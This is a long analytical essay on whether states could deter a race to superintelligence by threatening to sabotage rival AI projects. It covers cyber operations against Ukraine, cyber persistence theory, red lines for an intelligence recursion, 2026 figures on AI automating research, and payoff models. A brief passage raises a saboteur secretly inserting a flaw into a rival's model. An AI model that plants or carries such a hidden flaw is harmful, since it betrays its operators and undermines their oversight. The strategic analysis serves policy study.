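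### Weapons that lose their value on display

The Soviet Union could parade a missile through Moscow and still fire it later, but a state that showed its rival how it would break into a data centre would be telling the rival what to repair. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that a cyber operation usually fails once it is discovered, because the victim can delete the malicious software and fix the flaw that let it in. Lonergan (2025) sees the same problem in military AI, writing in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that opacity and the incentive to keep capabilities secret make it especially hard to signal strength by revealing them.

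Hidden access to a network can also disappear before anyone uses it, since companies update software and replace equipment. An intruder with a 10% chance of losing access each month has only a 28% chance of keeping it for a year. A missile in a silo doesn't lose its value this quickly. A state that wants to hold sabotage in reserve must keep breaking in, and it has a reason to use its access before losing it.

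A state can show its general skill without revealing its current access by using one method on a minor target and keeping others secret. But even a minor attack teaches the rival something. After hackers cut power to part of Ukraine in 2015, the utilities restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. When hackers attacked the grid again in 2016, the operator had learned from the earlier attack and restored power in 75 minutes.

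### Five attacks on Ukraine

The two blackouts come from Maschmeyer's study of five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. He argues that hackers face a trade-off among three things they want:

- speed, meaning how soon an operation produces its effect;
- intensity, meaning how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches;
- control, meaning how reliably the hackers can produce the effect they intended and no other.

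Increasing the speed of a cyberattack, the damage it does or the hackers' control over it usually reduces the other two. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Hackers who want to do more damage must get into more systems or better-protected ones, which takes longer and increases the risk of discovery. The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges required precise adjustment and took five years to develop.

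| Operation | Time taken | What happened | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the system from backups before the vote | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Hackers made a basic error, and the operator restored power in 75 minutes | Negligible |
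| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data-destroying software spread widely, including to unintended targets | Significant |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Hackers disrupted a small number of systems | Negligible |

The 2015 blackout affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population, and the hackers needed luck even for that. All of the power companies had found signs of the intrusion months earlier but had done nothing. NotPetya was the only operation that measurably hurt Ukraine's economy, and Maschmeyer attributes its reach to a loss of control. A state that wanted to damage one AI project without starting a wider crisis would be unlikely to choose a weapon that could spread beyond its control.

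Russia should have found these attacks easier to carry out than most states would. It had spies inside Ukrainian institutions, many Ukrainian industrial sites used Russian technology, and the two languages are similar. Maschmeyer therefore treats the conflict as a hard test of his theory. But the conflict involves only one attacker and one victim. He also measures success mainly by changes in the balance of power, while a saboteur of an AI project might be satisfied with a few months' delay.

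Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, maintaining that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Stopping an intelligence recursion would be important and urgent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, but the two attacks on Ukraine's grid took 19 and 31 months, so a saboteur would probably have to break into a project long before it approached the red line.

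The power grid is an imperfect model for an AI project. A company can't finish a corrupted training run by switching to manual control, and it may not notice the corruption at all. But engineers save copies of a model during training, so they could return to an earlier one, much as the election commission restored its backups. Sabotage would do the most damage if nobody noticed it for a long time.

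### Competition without threats

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think deterrence is the wrong model for most of what states do in cyberspace, and their 2022 book sets out an alternative, cyber persistence theory. Carnegie Endowment's *New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022) describes rivals running long campaigns to spy, steal and spread disinformation, rather than launching the digital Pearl Harbor that strategists had long feared. These campaigns have caused too little damage to justify an armed response.

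Fischerkeller and Harknett derive this pattern from the structure of the internet. Its users are interconnected, so states are in contact constantly, not only during crises. Software always has flaws, so each state must assume that others can exploit its systems. The network is also resilient, so states can exploit flaws on a large scale without fearing that it will collapse. A state that waits for an attack and then retaliates therefore keeps losing ground to states that don't wait. It does better by constantly finding and fixing its own weaknesses while exploiting its rivals'.

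In *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, Fischerkeller (2023) argues that under nuclear deterrence a state's security depends on its adversary deciding not to attack, whereas in cyberspace it depends on keeping the initiative. Rivals in cyberspace present each other with faits accomplis, such as a stolen design, that are each too small to go to war over. Many such gains can add up to a strategic advantage.

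States nevertheless limit themselves. Once an operation does as much harm as an armed attack, the victim can claim a right to respond with conventional weapons, and the contest becomes far less predictable. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the contest below that threshold "agreed competition", although states have signed no agreement and find the limits by acting and watching how others react. Fischerkeller (2018) acknowledged in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* that this competition was still maturing and that states might disagree about which operations were acceptable. No state has yet established how its rivals would react to the sabotage of a superintelligence project.

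This theory influenced American policy. In 2018 the military's Cyber Command adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement", which includes disrupting hostile hackers as close as possible to where they operate. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) note that the command's strategy document did not discuss the risk of escalation, but they conclude that fears of an uncontrollable spiral are unwarranted.

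Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a state would constantly steal research, copy models and perhaps quietly damage projects, rather than wait for its rival to cross a red line. It would keep each operation below the level that would justify war. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this view when they say that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on AI data centres, because that is already their job. Theft may be especially attractive. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's model is a kind of maiming, since it narrows the rival's lead.

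Fischerkeller and Harknett say that constant contact ends if a state cuts its systems off from the wider network, so an isolated AI project would be partly outside their theory. They also accept, in Lawfare, that deterrence is the right strategy for armed conflict. A cyberattack that openly destroyed a data centre might count as an armed attack, and the victim's military threats would then matter more than its hacking skills.

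Other scholars reject parts of Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory. Gartzke, Lindsay and Joshua Rovner regard most cyber operations as an intelligence contest, in which states use old methods of deception on a larger scale. Maschmeyer doubts that the gains from such operations are large. But Fischerkeller and Harknett point out that their theory and the intelligence-contest view both predict that most cyber activity will stay short of war.

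### Do cyberattacks start wars?

Available evidence suggests that cyberattacks rarely lead to wars. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states and found that only 20 engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011. Maschmeyer cites their 2015 book, *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities*, as evidence that cyber conflict has stayed below the threshold of war.

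Erica Lonergan, then publishing as Erica Borghard, and Shawn Lonergan explained this restraint in a 2019 article, "Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation". A state that wants to retaliate by hacking may not have access to a suitable target at the right moment, because preparation takes so long. The effects are uncertain and usually limited. Governments seldom think a cyberattack has done enough harm to justify retaliating with military force. They developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*.

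Hacking may help a government avoid a war by giving leaders a way to act without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and American officials told reporters that the United States had launched a cyberattack instead. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that cyber operations can work as a safety valve in a crisis.

The record is only partly reassuring for MAIM, because it consists mostly of operations that states deliberately kept mild. If hackers avoid the targets most likely to provoke a war, the absence of wars doesn't show what would happen if they attacked those targets. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite RAND researcher Martin Libicki's argument that the risk of escalation depends on how much the victim values the target. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its future would value its leading AI project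 more than almost anything else.

The datasets also contain only the operations that researchers know about. A critic writing in Lawfare warned that the stability of the first three decades of constant contact might not last as geopolitical crises multiply. The evidence is strongest for theft and minor disruption, which might slow an AI project without stopping it.

### Can an unseen weapon deter?

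Anonymous sabotage can ruin a project, but it deters a state only if that state expects sabotage before deciding whether to race. The state needs some reason to believe that the cyberweapon exists and would probably work, but doesn't have to see it.

The example used earlier to describe the sabotage contest shows how strong this belief must be. A state got 0.50 by holding back, 0.55 by racing without interference, and 0.30 by racing and suffering a long delay. If s is its estimate of the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth

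0.55(1 − s) + 0.30s = 0.55 − 0.25s

The value of racing falls below 0.50 once s passes 20%. If racing without interference were worth 0.70, because the state was less afraid of catastrophe, s would have to pass 50%. A vague fear of foreign hackers might therefore deter a state that was only slightly tempted to race. A strongly tempted state would need better evidence of the threat, which its rival would be reluctant to provide.

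A hidden capability can also deter more than its actual strength justifies. A government that knows its companies have poor security, and remembers the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, may imagine that its rivals can do almost anything. This would help MAIM for a while, but one failed attack or a thorough security review could end the effect. Underestimating a rival is more dangerous, because a confident government could race ahead and cross a red line that the rival was able and willing to enforce.

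Deterrence also requires reassurance. Lonergan, drawing on Schelling, notes that the target must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. Suppose that sabotage has a 40% chance of success and happens only if a state races. Racing is worth 0.45 in the example, so the state should hold back and keep 0.50. Now suppose that hackers attack its AI companies whether or not it races, with the same chance of success, and that a successful attack reduces the value of holding back to 0.30. Holding back is then worth only 0.42 on average, so the state does better to race.

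Cyber persistence theory therefore poses a serious problem for MAIM. If rivals sabotage one another continually, sabotage may delay AI projects but gives no state a reason to slow down. To deter, a state must refrain from attacking when its rival shows restraint. The rival must also be able to tell that it is not being attacked, which is difficult because computer systems often fail by accident.

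Hendrycks and Khoja offer the American power grid as an example of deterrence without precise red lines, but the threat in that case was military retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons. If that threat explains why nobody has attacked the grid, the example shows that military force can deter cyberattacks, but doesn't show that cyberattacks can deter. The same threat might also protect American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review to argue that MAIM attacks could themselves be deterred in this way.

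Other evidence suggests that states can deter particular attacks more easily than hacking in general. Lonergan finds that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity broadly but have done better at deterring specific attacks in certain contexts. Nye thinks it may be easier to deter a major state such as China from acts of force than to deter smaller groups from lesser harm. This is reassuring about the risk of cyberwar, but it is a problem for MAIM, which depends on states being willing to carry out serious sabotage.

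### Does AI favour the attacker?

AI could weaken some of these objections by making sabotage faster and more reliable. Lonergan expects AI to help attackers find flaws and develop ways to exploit them faster and at greater scale, but also to speed up defence. Companies can use the same AI systems to find the flaws they need to fix.

The balance depends on which side AI helps more. In the earlier example, an intruder had a 10% chance of losing access each month. If it needs 12 months inside the network to prepare its sabotage, it has a 28% chance of keeping access that long. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the preparation time to four months, triples the monthly chance of losing access, or does both.

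| Who benefits from AI | Preparation time | Monthly chance of losing access | Chance of staying until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 months | 10% | 28% |
| Attacker only | 4 months | 10% | 66% |
| Defender only | 12 months | 30% | 1% |
| Both | 4 months | 30% | 24% |

If attackers and defenders improve equally, the intruder's chances barely change. Showing that an AI system can break into computers is therefore not enough without also testing how well AI defenders on the same network can find and remove the intruder. The figures also leave out how well the attacker can control the effects. Software that chooses its own targets might work much faster than human hackers and still spread far beyond its intended victims, as NotPetya did.

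In the case that most worries MAIM's supporters, the target would be the country with the best AI, which it could use to defend itself. A rival several months behind would be attacking with weaker systems, and the gap might widen during an intelligence recursion. This favours early sabotage, before the leader's defences improve. The technical advantage matters less if the leader neglects security, as many AI companies have, or if the saboteur has already recruited someone inside the project.

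## Would a state know when to strike?

Sabotage works best early in an AI project, before its owner's defences improve, but that is also when a rival has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues tie the most serious threats to an intelligence recursion. Such a threat can deter a government only if its rival can see the recursion begin and act before it ends, because a government that expects to go unnoticed has little reason to hold back.

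### What intelligence services could miss

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres. AI also advances through better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, and little of this progress is visible in satellite images.

His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less on it than American companies spent on their best models, and credited the saving partly to better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But R1 brought DeepSeek close to the American leaders, not ahead of them, so it is better evidence that spies can miss a rival catching up than that they would miss a bid for dominance.

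Arnold also worries about false alarms and missed warnings. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing while China reached superintelligence first.

Even a large change inside a data centre may not be visible from outside. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, for one kind of training, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers gave more chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Anyone measuring the electricity supply would probably have seen little sign that OpenAI had cut back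 its most advanced work.

A state would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier AI, some working at several sites. He thinks China has an easier time watching its rival, because American companies are badly protected and Chinese ones have close ties to a government that hunts for spies. American analysts can at least examine the models that Chinese companies release openly.

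A government that caught a rival spying more closely could reasonably assume theft, because the access needed to judge a project's progress toward superintelligence would also let a spy steal the research. Either side might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced.

A government can misread good evidence. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could watch an American recursion closely without understanding what it meant. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.

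Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race for superintelligence, not on MAIM. But the threat of sabotage has to work under the same conditions, and it becomes less effective the less each side can see.

### Is the red line too late?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, sets out conditions for successful deterrence in the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line. A state must not be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly.

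Abecassis thinks that an intelligence recursion is a poor red line because it might run too quickly for anyone to respond. Even if there were time to respond, a rival that waited for the recursion would be reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". An AI system that writes software by itself is acceptable under MAIM, but the same system might soon produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to act after the system could write software by itself and before it could produce such a weapon.

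How much this matters depends on the time available. Suppose a rival needs two months to detect and confirm a recursion, one month to decide what to do, and three to break in and cause damage. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the rival has six months to spare. If it takes four months, the sabotage comes two months too late. Breaking in beforehand would cut the response to three months, leaving a month to spare even in the four-month case, but the rival would have to prepare its attack before knowing whether it had a reason to use it. The target would also change quickly during a recursion. If research ran at ten times its old speed, the project would make five years' worth of ordinary progress during a six-month response.

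A rival could set an earlier threshold for striking, at AI systems capable of a recursion even if nobody has started one. Abecassis doubts that this would help. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so the threshold would include ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and better tools can make a finished model more capable. A foreign government would have to judge a model's capabilities with less information than its developers have.

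A state could also avoid provoking a response by moving in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing. Delaney imagines the United States slowly adding chips and enlarging its training runs, so that China never sees a sudden change that would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. They add that for countries that are not recognised nuclear powers, the red line is building a bomb at all, which is also fairly clear.

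Abecassis would rather draw the line at making advanced chips, or at gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. This would be much easier to verify with inspectors and satellites. But it would also hold back useful AI, and the United States and China have already built many such data centres. A state that adopted this line now would have to demand that its rival give up something it already has. This is compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

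### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about speed by saying that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. Delaney also thinks this is likely. He argues that a very fast recursion would catch China unprepared, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, so China would have no need to attack. MAIM therefore fits best with speeds in between. In the example above, six months is the shortest recursion that an unprepared rival could stop.

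Delaney also defends vague red lines. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a member country shot it down, yet he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it were sure that none would. By the same reasoning, an American government unsure of China's limits might not test them. But a pilot knows when he is near a border, while the managers of an AI company may not know which parts of their work look threatening in Beijing. A vague threat cannot make them avoid a limit they don't know they are approaching.

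Early, low-level sabotage might show a rival where the red line is. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a last resort if all other communication fails, and Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor damage, which would leave time to negotiate. But even a victim that recognises the sabotage has to guess what provoked it. A company that was enlarging its data centre, automating its research and selling software to the military could easily stop the wrong activity after someone ruined one of its training runs.

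Inspections could make the line clearer, and Hendrycks and Khoja say inspections could also let states draw it earlier, leaving more time to react. Abecassis finds this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. He suggests that a state might have to escape the circle by threatening things unconnected with dangerous AI, and he doubts that anyone could trust information obtained by such blackmail.

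The circle may be easier to escape than he suggests, since companies sometimes publish what a rival would want to know. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released figures on how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, was doing. By the next morning, readers in China could see them in a Chinese news article, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Nobody had to threaten Anthropic to get them, although a government might doubt figures a company chose to release about itself.

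### The red line in 2026

Anthropic's figures use a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

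Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and reached level 5 in none of the work Anthropic measured. These figures are rough. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the results. An error in how Claude judges its own work could therefore affect the whole index.

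The change was still fast. If the share led by Claude followed the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of a new technology, it would pass half in late October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Two measurements are far too few to establish that curve. Even at 90%, people would still be supervising, so Anthropic would not have crossed the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and they had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it says this system would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach that goal, too,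 without crossing the line.

AI's effect on the pace of research is harder to judge. In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

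The two estimates are closer than they look. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the past. METR's central figure on one index was 1.9 times the past pace, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, still short of double. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

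A rival looking for a recursion could have drawn its line in several places.

| Possible red line | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents work more hours than the human researchers | OpenAI passed it after the start of June, and its agents were working 3.1 days for each human working day by mid-August |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | Anthropic passed it by August |
| Models improve twice as fast as before | Anthropic had perhaps reached it by October |
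| AI does all the research without human direction | Neither company has reported reaching it |

Under the proposal's own definition, a rival had no grounds to call any of this a recursion. It is a strength that the definition is clear about 2026, when a rival should wait. But a nervous government could have chosen any of the other lines in the table and defended its choice. The proposal's line is also the last in the table, so a rival that waits for it would let a project pass all the others.

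Companies and their critics could not agree on whether much milder thresholds had been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of where it stood.

The newsletter also points out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Wildeford noted that the acceleration appears only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. These specialists are in the same country as the companies, and some regularly test their models, yet the published evidence alone would have misled them. A foreign intelligence service without a source inside Anthropic would probably have underestimated the change too.

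### Striking too early or too late

A government that strikes too early risks a war over a harmless project. If it strikes too late, the rival may already have superintelligence. Gathering more evidence makes the first mistake less likely, but it takes time, which makes the second more likely.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 foreign AI projects look suspicious, and 50 of them are really heading for a recursion. The government's analysts can raise the alarm on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence.

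| Policy | Recursions caught | Recursions missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on weak evidence | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Wait for strong evidence | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Wait for strong evidence, with inspections | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% |

The first policy catches 80% of the recursions but raises a false alarm over 10% of the 950 harmless projects. Most of its alarms are wrong because harmless projects are much more common. The second policy catches only half the recursions but raises a false alarm over 2% of the harmless projects.

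Attacking on weak evidence instead of waiting for strong evidence prevents 15 missed recursions and causes 76 more needless attacks. Weak evidence is therefore enough if missing a recursion is more than about five times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A government that expected a missed recursion to mean permanent subordination could easily think so, and 70% of its attacks would then hit harmless projects. By the same calculation, a government that feared nuclear retaliation for a needless attack would hold back if it had only weak evidence.

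Inspections reduce the number of missed recursions without adding false alarms, so both governments would gain from them, but each would have to reveal a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and feared that publishing it would help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could give others a roadmap. An inspector from a rival state would need to see much of the same evidence.

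## Would a state stop racing under threat of sabotage?

Even if a rival can see an AI project clearly and could strike in time, the threat may not persuade the state building it to stop. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that it would. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way. If so, the state has little reason to stop before it is attacked.

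### The racing state's calculation

Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence first, r the value of restraint, K the cost of trying and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. If a sabotaged state ends up where halting would have left it, its average payoffs are:

Racing: (1 − s)V + sr − K

Halting: r

It therefore races when

(1 − s)(V − r) > K

With the illustrative values V = 1, r = 0.5 and K = 0.05, the state races unless s exceeds 90%. Even if sabotage would ruin 80% of projects, racing is worth 0.55 on average, compared with 0.50 for halting.

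The earlier example of hidden cyberweapons had much lower thresholds, 20% and 50%, because it assumed that sabotage would leave the racing state at 0.30, well below the 0.50 it would get by holding back. The RAND objection removes that gap. The strength of the objection depends on whether a failed bid really leaves a state no worse off than halting, and on how much the bid costs. The next table changes one number at a time.

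| Change to the example | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | Above 90% |
| Successful sabotage also brings a punishment of 0.2 | Above about 64% |
| A state that halts receives an extra 0.2 | Above 50% |
| Trying costs 0.2 instead of 0.05 | Above 60% |
| Trying costs nothing | No chance short of certainty |
| Winning is worth 0.6 instead of 1 | Above 50% |

The second row adds punishment to denial. Abecassis thinks MAIM would need both. Delay alone seems too mild to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that a rival will. The threat would probably have to extend to things unrelated to AI, which is more dangerous for both sides.

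Nuclear deterrence works differently because the punishment is enormous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the paper that contains Tan's preemption game, gives the condition for a nuclear first strike. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of trying, the strike pays only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

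If the strike has an even chance of working, with D = 10 and I = 0.05, the prize must be worth more than 10.1. If D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 100.1. In the model's AI race, no comparable threat holds the leader back, and a state that waits still suffers if the leader loses control of its system. Sabotage would restore some of the missing deterrent, but only a little if it destroys only the project.

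Rewarding a state that halts works better in the example than punishing one that doesn't, because the reward is certain and the punishment comes only if sabotage succeeds. The most obvious reward is the rival's restraint. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. In that case halting would not be as bad as being sabotaged, since a state that halts gets an agreement and a victim of sabotage may not. But a government that expects its rival to keep racing will value this reward less. If r is 0.2, the threshold rises to about 94%.

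Trying may cost the American government very little, since private companies pay for most frontier AI. Abecassis adds that when development is private, a country can race without anyone having decided that it should, because officials who fear spoiling its chance of winning may leave the companies alone.

He also sees a reason the threat might work better than these averages suggest. Governments often dislike gambles, and one that expected sabotage to succeed four times out of five might halt even though racing would be better on average. Under the RAND assumption, however, each failure leaves the state only 0.05 worse off than halting, so a cautious government would risk little by racing. Caution matters more if a failed bid would waste a huge investment or start a war. Leaders who expect to be conquered if they don't race may accept risks they would normally avoid.

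The threat might even encourage a state to hurry. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack could use its new power to prevent it. In the notation above, s would fall as the project speeds up. A government that expected this would see a head start as protection against sabotage as well as a way to win the prize.

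### Changing how a state races

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state that pursued superintelligence at all costs would have to divert research money to protection, and that each round of pressure would make the next more believable. They doubt that any government that foresaw this would keep racing.

Their most interesting point is that a threat can change how a state races. Because MAIM reserves its most serious threats for an intelligence recursion, the racing state has a reason to choose safer methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state can pursue a recursion, worth 1 if it succeeds, or keep people in charge of the research, which is slower and worth 0.8. Pursuing either one subtracts 0.05 from the state's payoff, and failure again leaves the state at 0.5.

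| Choice | Chance that sabotage succeeds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion, no threat | 0% | 0.95 |
| Supervised research, no threat | 0% | 0.75 |
| Recursion, under threat | 80% | 0.55 |
| Supervised research, mostly left alone | 10% | 0.72 |
| Halting | None | 0.50 |

Without a threat, the state chooses a recursion. The threat makes supervised research the better choice, but it is too weak to make the state halt, since a recursion is still worth more than 0.50. The state would switch to supervised research if the chance of successful sabotage were above 46%, whereas a state with no safer method would stop only if the chance were about 90%.

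This works only if the rival can tell supervised research from a recursion and mostly leaves supervised research alone. If sabotage had an 80% chance of ruining either one, supervised research would be worth 0.51 and the state would go back to a recursion. Supervised research might also reach superintelligence eventually, so the threat would bring delay and better supervision but not a permanent halt.

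Hendrycks and Khoja also treat fortifying a project while refusing to negotiate as proof of belligerence, after which rivals could "justifiably consider sober next steps". But a state might fortify its project for defensive reasons, and two of the three RAND critics now recommend something similar. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities while promising not to attack China's, so that both sides expect a first strike to fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI facilities more resilient, without trying to restrict the pace of AI.

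Such fortifications could still alarm a rival, as the MAIM proposal itself warns. Refusing inspections would be better evidence than building thick walls, but a government might refuse them only to protect its companies' secrets.

### How long would sabotage delay a project?

The calculation so far treats sabotage as either succeeding or failing, but a damaged project can recover. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild, move its training, spread it over many sites or use hardened bunkers. They think better algorithms and decentralised training are making AI less dependent on particular buildings.

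Abecassis doubts that physical damage would spread far enough. He writes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips belong to different organisations and differ in design, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread to the rest. Missiles would also have difficulty hitting enough sites. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

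Abecassis has seen the same thing in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, in which the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt development. He admits the sample is small, and the result also depends on how well the organisers assumed sabotage works, since nobody has tested sabotage on a real frontier project.

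A state's decision to race depends heavily on the chance that a sabotaged project recovers. Suppose three in ten sabotaged projects recover in time to win. Even if every project were sabotaged, the state would fail only 70% of the time, below the 90% needed to deter it, so it would race. If sabotage also brought the punishment of 0.2, whether or not the project recovered, racing would be worth 0.40 and the state would halt.

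A rival could also attack repeatedly, which would make recovery less likely. Barnett and Scher think the threat alone could make countries police themselves and avoid provocative projects, but they are very unsure whether such a regime would arise or last. They write that a stable regime would require each side to keep a clear view of the other's projects and the means to sabotage them.

Sabotage may become harder with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask how vulnerable a large, well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack. They suggest AI-driven advances in surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, because defenders would monitor their own facilities more closely.

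Delaney gives reasons to expect more from sabotage. One is the cost of protecting data centres. Another is that a saboteur might secretly insert a flaw into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military work, which is where a decisive advantage would come from. A false claim would take almost no effort, although it would become less convincing each time engineers searched for the flaw and found nothing.

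Even a short delay could make a state lose the race if its lead is equally short. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. A state with a two-year lead could be delayed by six months and still come first.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney combines these considerations into a probability that MAIM describes what will happen. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage. His argument has three premises, to which he gives these chances:

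1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will act, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months.

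In support of the second premise, he argues that governments go to great lengths to protect their sovereignty, and that no American promise made before a victory could bind Washington afterwards. Programming American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments would partly remedy this, though he thinks Washington might not want to restrict itself that much. China might still hold back because it feared escalation, or because it expected to stay close behind by stealing American models. Missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would also break strong international norms.

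For the third, he notes that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. Washington might also save face by attributing a slowdown to its own safety concerns. But American officials might see concessions as weakness, or assume that Beijing was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action. Wildeford and Delaney add that Washington might also refuse a settlement because it hopes to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, and a settlement might prevent that.

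Delaney's second premise depends on what China believes about the third, although he calls the premises "largely independent". He himself says that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce American resistance. In the earlier example of the sabotage contest, the rival should tolerate the project if it sees more than a 21% chance of war. Delaney's figures leave a 40% chance that the United States refuses to back down. If Chinese officials thought that refusal meant war, and shared that example's payoffs, they would not attack. If they thought it meant only that the Americans would rebuild, they might attack.

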